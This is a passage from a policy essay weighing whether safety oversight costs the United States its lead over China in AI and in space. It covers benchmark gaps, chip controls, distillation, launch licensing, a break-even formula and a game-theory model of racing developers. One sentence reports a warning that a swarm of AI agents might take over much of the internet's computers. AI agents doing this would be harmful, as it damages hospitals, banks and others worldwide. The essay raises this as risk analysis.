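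Ding replied to Anthropic in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He had studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. AI already requires similar changes in how people work. When three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand, the team spent every Friday for a time cleaning up "AI slop". Ding expects such changes to take much longer across a whole army or economy.

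He also thinks China is worse at diffusion than Americans assume. It has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI follows the same pattern, China could match the best American model and still benefit less from AI. The Chinese government is trying to improve diffusion. According to JPMorganChase, China is betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems, while the United States is betting on the most advanced models.

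One of Ding's readers objected that he had barely considered AI that improves itself. This is the main weakness in his argument, because past technologies did not help design their successors or install themselves. His evidence also applies poorly to cyberattacks, because a small team with one exceptional model could break into a power company without first reorganising an economy. Ding replies that AI may help defenders as much as attackers. His case is strongest on economic growth and large military organisations, where it suggests that a lead of a few months has little effect on national power.

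### Chinese models in American companies

Some American companies already build on Chinese AI. Many Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Ding gives the example of Perplexity, an American AI company that offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 model retrained to remove Chinese censorship. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

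Much of these models' appeal comes from their quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anthropic replies that businesses still use open-weight models less than closed ones, and that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

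By Sacks's definition, the United States suffers a small defeat when an American company builds on a Chinese model, and the two chairs called the trend a security risk. But the company also gets the benefit of Chinese research at little cost, and nobody in China can switch off a copy that runs on the company's own machines. Users in each country can therefore share in the gains from the other's advances, which makes it harder for either country to keep the advantage to itself. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, similarly argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

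### What China says it wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race with China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of this race, for superintelligence and lasting dominance, is pursued almost entirely by the West. He does see a race to artificial general intelligence, but between companies based mainly in the United States.

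Chinese policy documents mostly support him:

- In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.
- The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.
- The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

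China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, according to a Transformer article that draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence is also less dramatic than the English one, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

A government could leave a superintelligence programme out of its published plans, but it would find the necessary chips harder to hide. The Transformer article reports no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which is better evidence that China has no such programme than the wording of its plans. Investment levels also suggest that it has none. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised around $2 billion from its funding rounds and initial public offering combined, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into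 OpenAI.

Still, "fiction" is too strong a word for the whole rivalry. China's 2017 goal was to lead the world in AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence suggests that China is not sprinting for superintelligence, but it does not show that China is content to come second. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start to race if it believes the United States is racing.

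### How far behind Chinese models are

Satellite photographs of Soviet launch sites showed that the missile gap Kennedy had warned of did not exist. Outsiders can check the gap between American and Chinese AI more easily, because Chinese laboratories release many of their models, but testers use different measures and get very different results.

Some organizations estimate, in months, how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the federal government's AI testing center, ran a suite of benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. DeepSeek made its own estimate, reported in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

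Other sources compare the scores of American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap had "closed almost completely", and *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) gives the report's figure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays numbers from Bloomberg Intelligence, while *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a lower figure. *美国大模型为何再度领先* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports the latest scores, which come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

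| Source | Date or period | Chinese models compared with American ones |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind |
| CFR, quoting DeepSeek | Spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months behind |
| Qi, citing Stanford HAI | 2026 report | 2.7% behind |
| ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6% behind, down from 9% in May |
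| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% behind |
| 祁 | December 2026 | 47 points against 65, or 28% behind |

Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October by adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions, so the jump from 3% to 28% does not mean that Chinese models suddenly got worse. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best-placed Chinese model on the old version, fell from fourth in the world to twelfth on the new one. On easy tests, strong models all score near the top and the differences between them shrink. The estimates in months are therefore more useful for following the gap over time than percentages from different tests.

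The gap probably widened in late 2026. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible delay at up to nine months, and CFR and 祁 point to American laboratories' use of AI to build better AI. If they are right, the feedback Anthropic described may have begun. But nine months is well within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023, so it is too early to say that China can no longer keep up.

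American models seem to be further ahead in hacking than in most other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is the reason. Developers can improve a model by training it on a stronger model's answers, but Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers contain little about hacking for a rival to copy. The measurement is uncertain, because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If the finding holds up, the United States has its largest lead in hacking, where being ahead for a short time matters most.

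It is harder to test whether China would hold back if American companies slowed down. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, argues that it probably would. He writes that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and rely on distillation, so they advance mainly at the pace of American firms. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that supports AI rules. Ding disputes how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Even if Hyams is right, the laboratories could keep copying existing American models for some months, and would close much of the gap before they ran out of material.

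Chinese laboratories also show little restraint. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. The Chinese government is more cautious about AI. Hyams notes that in September 2026 the head of its Ministry of State Security called AI a threat to Communist Party rule and urged tighter control. But such controls protect the party and may not slow the development of more capable models.

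For AI, the first premise is partly true. Being first brings an advantage in cyber operations, and possibly in other military uses, but so far it has lasted months. It would last longer only if AI research sped up so much that followers could not keep pace, and the scores from late 2026 are the first hint of that. The second premise is about half right. China is close and wants to lead, but nobody has shown that its government is racing towards superintelligence or would ignore an American slowdown. A widening gap would also make it harder to hold both premises at once, because the further China falls behind, the more time the United States has for testing.

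### What a winner would hold in space

The United States won a race to the Moon in 1969. It landed six crews by the end of 1972, and then no country sent people back to the surface for more than half a century. The victory brought prestige and engineering experience, but no territory or lasting control of the Moon.

Advocates of a new race reply that the prize is now a small number of valuable places. Near the Moon's south pole, some ridges are sunlit for most of the year and are close to permanently dark craters that probably contain ice. A base there could have both solar power and water.

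The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds both the United States and China, limits what the first arrival could do with such a site:

- No country may claim any part of the Moon, whether by declaring sovereignty, by using it or by occupying it.
- All countries have free access to all areas.
- Each country must act with "due regard" for the others' interests, and must consult them first if its plans could cause harmful interference.
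- Countries must open their lunar stations to visits from other parties to the treaty, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice.

In practice, the first country to arrive could still keep others at a distance. A spacecraft that lands near a base can blast it with dust and rock, so the duty of due regard would discourage a second country from landing close by. Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, used this argument in August 2025 to speed up work on a lunar reactor, warning that the first country to place one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone". The Artemis Accords, a set of principles drawn up by the United States and its partners, provide for temporary "safety zones" around lunar operations. China has not signed them, and no treaty limits the size of a zone. American law also lets companies own the materials they extract, which the Outer Space Treaty neither clearly permits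 nor forbids. The winner of a race could therefore gain practical control of a few good sites, but not of the whole Moon.

Speed brings a clearer legal advantage in orbit. Satellites need radio frequencies, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, generally gives priority to the system whose government filed first. Later systems must avoid interfering with it. To stop governments from hoarding frequencies, the agency requires an operator to begin using them within seven years of filing. A large constellation must then have 10% of its satellites in place within two years, half within five and all within seven. In December 2025, China filed plans for nearly 200,000 satellites, far more than it can launch soon. A country that launches often can turn its filings into lasting rights if it keeps replacing its satellites. Others can still use the same frequencies if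 they coordinate with it, so the advantage is not a monopoly.

Most of the military value of space lies close to Earth, where satellites watch for missile launches, guide weapons and carry messages. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, but it allows spy satellites and does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. The United States made about twice as many orbital launches as China in 2025, which helps it build large constellations and replace lost satellites. But a country with fewer launches can still threaten the leader's satellites, as China showed in 2007 when it destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Military superiority in space therefore has to be maintained year after year rather than won once.

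### The two Moon programmes

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Astronauts on the surface | 2028 | Before 2030 |
| Base | First parts of an outpost by 2030 | Basic research station by about 2035, with Russia |
| Nuclear reactor | Ready for launch by 2030 | Mid-2030s, with Russia |

NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of its Moon programme. Two months earlier, it had announced that Artemis III would test docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027, and that the first landing would wait until Artemis IV in 2028. The schedule depends on landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are still developing. SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, which first reached orbit only in September 2026 and must refuel in space before going to the Moon. China has been testing its own capsule, lander and rocket.

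The official dates are so close that a two-year American delay could let China land first. China's space agency announced its target in May 2023, well before Trump's orders, and has kept to it. Nothing suggests that it would wait if NASA slowed down.

The second premise is therefore stronger for the Moon than for AI, while the first is weaker. China is close and pressing ahead, but if the United States arrived second, it would lose mainly prestige and perhaps the best choice of polar sites. In Earth orbit, where the commercial and military stakes are higher, the United States is well ahead and an early start brings lasting benefits, though a rival can share or threaten them.

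## Does oversight cost the lead?

Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May 2026 because he feared it would reduce the United States' lead. The third premise of the case for speed is that oversight has this effect. This premise is easier to test than the other three because some of the delays and costs are on record.

A rule's effect on a lead depends on what it requires companies to do. A duty to publish a safety report costs money but need not cause delay. A licence delays a launch only if the rocket is finished before the licence arrives. A safety test can even save time if it catches a fault that would have grounded the rocket for months.

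### How long launch licences take

The FAA has 180 days to decide on a licence application. By June 2025 it had issued eight licences under Part 450, two of them after more than 180 days, and denied one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). In 2024 FAA officials said reviews averaged 151 days, but didn't say whether that included licences under the older rules. Blue Origin got a licence for New Glenn, its new heavy rocket, in 114 days.

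Companies describe much longer waits. Dave Cavossa, president of the industry's trade association, said that every Part 450 licence had far exceeded the 180-day limit, according to Ex Terra's *Industry Critical of the FAA for Space Launch Licensing Delays*. He was including the consultations in which a company and the FAA work out how the company will show that its rocket is safe, which take place before the 180 days start. Cavossa told a House committee in September 2024 that the consultations were "an endless back-and-forth process" and had lasted years for some companies. Defense Daily's *Wittman and Graves Prod FAA to Rectify ‘Extensive Delays’* reports that two members of the House Armed Services Committee made the same complaint.

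Companies complain most about these consultations, but the Congressional Research Service found no analysis of how long they take on average. FAA officials blamed slow reviews on incomplete applications and new kinds of rockets, and expected them to speed up with practice. Even so, Biden's transportation secretary set up a committee in November 2024 to recommend changes to Part 450, so dissatisfaction with the rules predates the current push for dominance.

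In the best-known complaint, SpaceX said its fifth Starship had been ready to fly since August 2024 but that it did not expect permission before November (AVweb, *FAA Under Fire For Space Launch Licensing Delays*). The FAA approved the flight on 12 October and SpaceX launched the next day, so the wait was about two months. SpaceX already had permission to repeat its fourth flight, but its new plan included catching the returning booster at the launch tower. The FAA (2026) says in its annual forecast that it has typically licensed one version of a rocket on one trajectory, so a company that keeps changing its design has to keep requesting licence modifications. Part 450 is supposed to let one licence cover several versions, routes and launch sites.

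Environmental reviews can also run late without delaying a launch. The FAA finished its main review of Starship's Texas site in June 2022, more than five months after its first target date. But SpaceX did not fire most of the booster's engines together until February 2023 and first flew the whole rocket that April, so the late review probably did little to delay flights.

A company can use one licence for many launches, so the burden falls mainly on new designs and much less on a rocket that flies every few days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that licensed launches and reentries rose from 9 in 2012 to 124 in 2023. SpaceX now conducts about five of every six American launches, mostly with its well-tested Falcon. The United States built its lead in launches under the licensing system, although the system may have held back SpaceX's competitors.

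### Launch pads and rockets

Launch sites are already short of room. The Space Force's two main ranges, in Florida and California, supported 175 launches in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Policy Sets Goal of Supporting 1,000 Rocket Launches a Year* (2026). That was nearly all launches from American soil that year. In July 2026 General Chance Saltzman, the outgoing head of the Space Force, said that "our existing resources will fail if we don't consider a cap" on launches. The Air Force Secretary told Congress that the service needed a third site for the largest rockets. A company with a faster licence would still have to wait for a pad, which is partly why Trump also used NSPM-17 to ask for plans to build more launch sites on federal land.

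Rockets may run short too. Novelly reports that the market research firm Quilty Space expects a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030. SpaceX is expected to retire Falcon, and by November 2026 a mishap had set back one of the few alternatives, United Launch Alliance's Vulcan.

An earlier problem with Vulcan gives an idea of how long a hardware fault can delay a rocket. In October 2024 the nozzle of a side booster broke off during a test flight. The rocket still reached its planned orbit and the FAA did not require an investigation, but the Space Force took nearly six months to certify Vulcan for its satellites. That is longer than the FAA's average licence review, and the delay came from a customer checking that the rocket was reliable.

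SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026) reports that licensed launches fell in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and also mentions bottlenecks. The fall alone cannot show how much licensing contributed, because pads and rockets were both scarce. Supporters of looser rules could still cite it, since all licensing moved to Part 450 in March 2026.

Licensing could matter more in the next few years. Novelly reports that some satellite companies are building their own rockets or booking launches with companies that have never flown one. Those rockets will need first licences, and companies report the longest waits for new rockets. If Falcon retires before its replacements have permission to fly, slow reviews will make the shortage worse.

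Some of that slowness comes from the regulator having too little money to hire enough reviewers, not from its safety standards. In October 2023 a SpaceX vice president, William Gerstenmaier, asked senators to double the budget of the FAA's space office. GAO had earlier found that the office knew too little about its employees' skills to be sure it had the right people. Former officials have suggested that launch companies pay fees towards the cost of regulation, as airlines do, but many in the industry object.

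### What the rules cost AI developers

American AI developers seldom have to wait for a permit, so most of what they pay for oversight is money. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the bill in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He supports AI safety rules and so has a reason to find them cheap, but he sets out his steps:

1. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work.
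2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would therefore add at most 0.1%.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff time and delay would raise the total to about 1%.
4. Later rules, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

Alexander estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years. If rules made training 2% more expensive, the advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. By the same estimate, that would shorten the lead by three to six days. All these inputs are guesses, and GPT-6 may have cost far less to train than he assumed. But even if the rules raised training costs by 10%, the lead would shrink by only two weeks to a month.

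His estimate covers laws aimed at the largest developers, such as California's and New York's. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination binds organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. As passed, it required a school or hospital that used AI to make decisions about people to assess the system every year, notify those affected and let them appeal. Alexander fears that some small organisations would give up on AI, but he has no figure for this. Rules like Colorado's have little to do with catastrophic risk, but they could hold the country back more than tests of frontier models do if Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology through the economy.

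Trump objects to "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", which he says could let China catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. Complying with fifty different sets of rules would cost more than complying with one, particularly for companies without large legal departments. That is a reason for a uniform federal rule, but it doesn't settle how strict the rule should be. California's and New York's laws on frontier models also overlap a good deal.

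The delays so far have been short. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the government's export controls took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days in June 2026. OpenAI took 13 days to move GPT-5.6 from limited preview to broad release, and the voluntary testing scheme allows the government up to 30 days. With China about seven months behind, a 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of the lead in publicly available models. It would shrink the research lead less, because the developer could keep using the model internally to build the next one. A rule that stopped training or internal use would delay that work too.

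Shortages of chips, electricity and people constrain developers more than oversight does. New power plants take years to build. Alexander says Mark Zuckerberg has offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, which would pay for 40 years of safety testing at the cost he estimates.

### China's own rules

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). Under a 2023 regulation, a company must register a generative model and test it before offering it to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on politically or socially sensitive topics, and the model must answer at least 90% of them correctly by the government's standard.

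These requirements caused delays. Some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Reviews became easier as officials gained experience, met often with companies, and left many details to technical standards that the companies helped write. Sheehan thinks money, researchers and computing power matter much more than regulation, and that China produces more top AI researchers than any other country.

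His evidence rules out the strong version of the third premise, that a country that regulates AI heavily must fall behind. The rules in force in the United States are also much lighter than China's. He does not claim that China's rules helped it catch up, and Chinese companies might have done it sooner without them.

### Chip controls, smuggling and model weights

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, but they slow China's AI development rather than America's. Alexander compares how much the controls help the American lead with how much safety rules would reduce it. The comparison uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026.

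| Change | American advantage in computing power |
|---|---|
| Safety rules make training 2% more expensive | Total power: from 10 times China's to an effective 9.8 times |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | Power added in 2026: from 31 times China's to 10 times |
| The government also allows sales of advanced chips | Power added in 2026: down to about 2 times China's |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the first covers all existing computing power and the other two cover one year's additions. Still, smuggling would remove about two thirds of the advantage in new computing power, while safety rules would remove about 2% of the overall advantage. Smugglers send chips through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls has around $50 million a year for its work on chips. An official whose only aim was to protect the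 lead would do better to increase that bureau's funding than to repeal safety tests.

The administration has not consistently followed this logic. David Sacks, who opposed many AI safety rules, also questioned the controls on chips. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers.

Supporters of such sales argue that controls push China to make its own chips. Speakers on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race* likewise say that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. Alexander replies that China has wanted independence in chips all along and would buy American ones while developing its own, which he expects to take about a decade. The low forecasts for Huawei's output suggest that China still needs foreign chips, but they can't show whether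 it would try less hard to make its own without the controls.

Alvin Graylin, a technology scholar at Stanford, doubts that export controls work at all. In Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the government was tightening the controls. His estimate of the gap is smaller than Epoch AI's or CAISI's. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The argument from the shrinking gap has the same limitation as Sheehan's evidence on regulation. China caught up despite a burden, but it might have caught up faster without one. Anyone who accepts this argument against chip controls should also accept it against the claim that regulation loses the race.

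Rules that protect a model's weights, or parameters, can also preserve a lead. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. California's law requires large developers to disclose how they secure unreleased weights, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule. It exists because people worried about AI safety wanted it, but it also protects against Chinese spies.

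A rival can also use distillation to copy much of what a model does, which requires only the model's answers. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, reports that in April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that do this. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, took up the problem after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis is less convinced that copying explains China's success, and argues in *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* that the United States cannot win just by restricting China and has to "out-build it".

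### Whether slowing America would slow China

If Hyams is right that Chinese laboratories advance mainly at the pace of American ones, American rules might slow both countries. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, a ChinaTechNews article that doesn't name the analysis's author, compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier behind it, who slows down when the boat does. The argument again depends on distillation, which Sheehan attributes to China's limited computing power.

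Some opponents of regulation warn that China would overtake a slower United States, but also say that China advances by copying American models. *America First*, a Substack essay, points out that if the second claim is true, the first is much less likely. It suggests that American companies could, without a treaty, slow their public releases together and still keep their lead. The essay calls this speculation, and also credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American ones have adopted.

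The speedboat comparison probably goes too far. A water skier sinks when the boat stops, but Chinese laboratories would still have their own chips, researchers and ideas. How much they would slow down depends on what share of each new Chinese model's ability comes from American models, which *America First* proposes measuring. Until someone does, the analysis gives reason to doubt that a short American delay would give China the lead, but it doesn't show that Chinese progress would stop.

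Measures against copying would also weaken the argument. If the United States cut off distillation, China would fall further behind at first, but its later progress would depend less on American releases. Chip controls could have a similar effect over a longer period if they led China to make its own good chips. An American slowdown would then do less to slow China. A government that wanted both a slowdown and these restrictions would get the most from the slowdown while China still depended on American models and chips.

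### Rules that prevent a setback

Accidents delay launches too. Payload's *The GAO Calls for the FAA to Improve Its Mishap Investigation Process* reports that 50 of 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023 ended in a mishap. A company usually has to find the cause before it flies that rocket again. The FAA supervised every investigation but let the company lead it, because the agency estimated that its own staff would take 10 to 20 times longer.

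When Rocket Lab's Electron failed in September 2023, the FAA approved the company's investigation in 36 days. A process ten times as long could have grounded Electron for a year, so how the FAA supervises investigations matters as much to the launch rate as whether it requires them. A safety rule that prevented the failure would have saved the 36 days and the rocket, but nobody has published an estimate of how many mishaps Part 450 prevents. Part 450 is meant to protect the public, and a rocket can fail to reach orbit without endangering anyone.

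The closest AI equivalent to a grounding was the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models. Rasser wants the government to have options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. A published procedure might have let officials require a particular fix while most customers kept their access. That form of oversight could have delayed Anthropic less than the improvised measure did.

Some benefits of testing do not depend on China. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that nobody would have told the United States to wait for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because cleaner air helps Americans whatever China does. A test that lets an American utility repair its software before hackers get hold of a new model has a similar benefit.

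The claim that testing saves time is harder to support for AI than for rockets. If every new model waited 30 days, the first wait alone would exceed the 18 days that Anthropic lost. Testing would save time overall only if it prevented much longer interruptions. Alexander describes one such interruption, in which a small AI disaster provokes the kind of reaction that the attacks of 11 September 2001 provoked in aviation. He thinks halving the chance of such a disaster would be worth adding 1% to the cost of training.

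## Is falling behind worse than an accident?

The fourth premise of the case for speed is that falling behind China would be worse than an accident. Skipping some safety checks may make American developers more likely to stay ahead, but also more likely to cause a disaster. Whether skipping them is worthwhile depends on how much it changes each probability and how bad falling behind or a disaster would be.

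### A break-even calculation

Let L be the loss to the United States if its rival wins, and A the loss from a catastrophic accident. Suppose that cutting oversight raises the chance of an American win by Δp and the chance of a catastrophe by Δq. The cut then avoids an expected loss of Δp × L and adds an expected loss of Δq × A, so speed pays only when:

Δp × L > Δq × A

If speed raises the odds of winning (Δp) by 5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe (Δq) by 1 point, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as losing. Nobody has measured either number, but Alexander's estimate that safety rules would shorten the American lead by three to six days suggests that Δp is small for tests that take little time. If dropping a test raised the odds of winning by 0.1 points and the risk of catastrophe by 1 point, it would be worthwhile only if losing were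 more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe.

The answer also depends on which accident people have in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $300 billion, then under the 5-point and 1-point figures, speed would be worthwhile if a Chinese win cost the United States more than $60 billion, which is less than the American economy produces in a day. Many people would believe a Chinese win would cost that much. If the accident could kill a large part of humanity, a Chinese win would have to be at least a fifth as bad for speed to be worthwhile, which is much harder to believe.

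The formula treats L and A as separate quantities, but they probably rise together, because AI powerful enough to make losing catastrophic would also make an accident catastrophic. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

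It also leaves out accidents that the rival might cause. If Chinese laboratories were more careless than American ones, a Chinese win would carry a risk of catastrophe that L should include. This is a good reason for a careful country to stay ahead, but it gets weaker as that country drops its own precautions. Delay would also do harm, whoever was ahead. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, people would die waiting for treatments.

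The most serious omission is the rival's response. If the US cuts safety and China responds by doing the same, the American gain in Δp may disappear while the extra risk remains.

### A model of a race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when every competitor makes this calculation at once. A journal published their model in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the model describes them with five variables:

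- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

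Each team's score is its capability minus its safety (c − s), and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it beats a more capable team with capability 0.9 and safety 1, which scores −0.1. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and everyone gets a payoff of zero.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, every team chooses a safety level of s = µ/(e × n), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

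For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The teams stop there because cutting safety further would bring no net gain. If one team cut its safety by another 0.01, it would be 1 percentage point more likely to win, but only half of wins avoid disaster, so the gain would be 0.005. The cut would also add a 1-point risk of disaster in the half of cases where this team wins, a loss of 0.005 that cancels the gain. At a safety level of 0.8, the gain would be 0.008 and the loss still 0.005, so both teams would keep cutting.

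Both teams accept an even chance of disaster, yet each still has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had been completely safe.

| Case | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1, capabilities unknown | 50% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% |
| µ of 2 instead of 1 | 0% |
| Both teams know both capabilities | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against a large field.

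Surprisingly, letting the teams see each other's capabilities does not reliably make the race safer. The leader then takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from trying to catch up, and its safety level is the gap between them divided by enmity (e). With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is only 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. A large, visible lead therefore allows caution, but a close race is very dangerous. AI companies are in a similar position, since public benchmarks show roughly where their competitors stand.

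Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so these percentages are not estimates of real risk. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, whereas rivals in AI have so far caught up within months. It treats safety purely as a handicap, although a test can prevent a serious setback, and it leaves out any government that could set a minimum level of safety for everyone. It still shows where the break-even calculation goes wrong. An official who assumes that the rival will not cut safety too will overestimate the gain from cutting it.

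The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are racing each other as well as China. A rule that bound all five would stop them from undercutting one another, even if China did nothing.

### Rocket accidents and AI accidents

The break-even calculation is different for rockets because their accidents are much smaller. At the White House's target of 1,000 launches and reentries a year, Part 450's limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch would allow an average of one public casualty every ten years. Loosening the limit tenfold would allow an average of one a year. A country might reasonably accept that for a real military or economic gain, as it accepts far more deaths on its roads.

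The record supports a low estimate of public deaths from launch accidents. Into the 2020s, no FAA-licensed commercial launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public. One of the worst launch accidents for bystanders happened in China in 1996, when a Long March rocket crashed near a village. The official death toll was six, though some foreign witnesses suspected it was much higher. The worst plausible case today is probably debris from a rocket such as Starship hitting an airliner, which could kill several hundred people.

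Speed is not worthwhile just because A is small, since L and Δp may be small too. L looks small for the race to the Moon, and Δp must be tiny for the FAA proposals that would save companies only a few thousand dollars. The argument for accepting more risk is stronger for Earth orbit, where an early start matters more.

Rocket accidents also fall on a fairly small group: the company, its workers, people near the launch site or under the flight path, and passengers in nearby aircraft. The law makes someone pay for much of the damage. American launch companies must normally carry insurance for up to $500 million in claims from the public, and the government may cover part of any claims above that. Under a 1972 treaty, the country that launches a rocket must pay for damage the rocket does abroad, on the ground or to aircraft, even if nobody was at fault.

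AI developers have no comparable insurance requirement or treaty. A model that spread through the internet could damage hospitals and banks in countries that had no say in how its developer tested it. An AI accident in either the United States or China would hurt the other, so each government has a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. Governments mostly lack that reason with rockets. The main exception is debris in orbit, which threatens every country's satellites.

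### The calls to slow down

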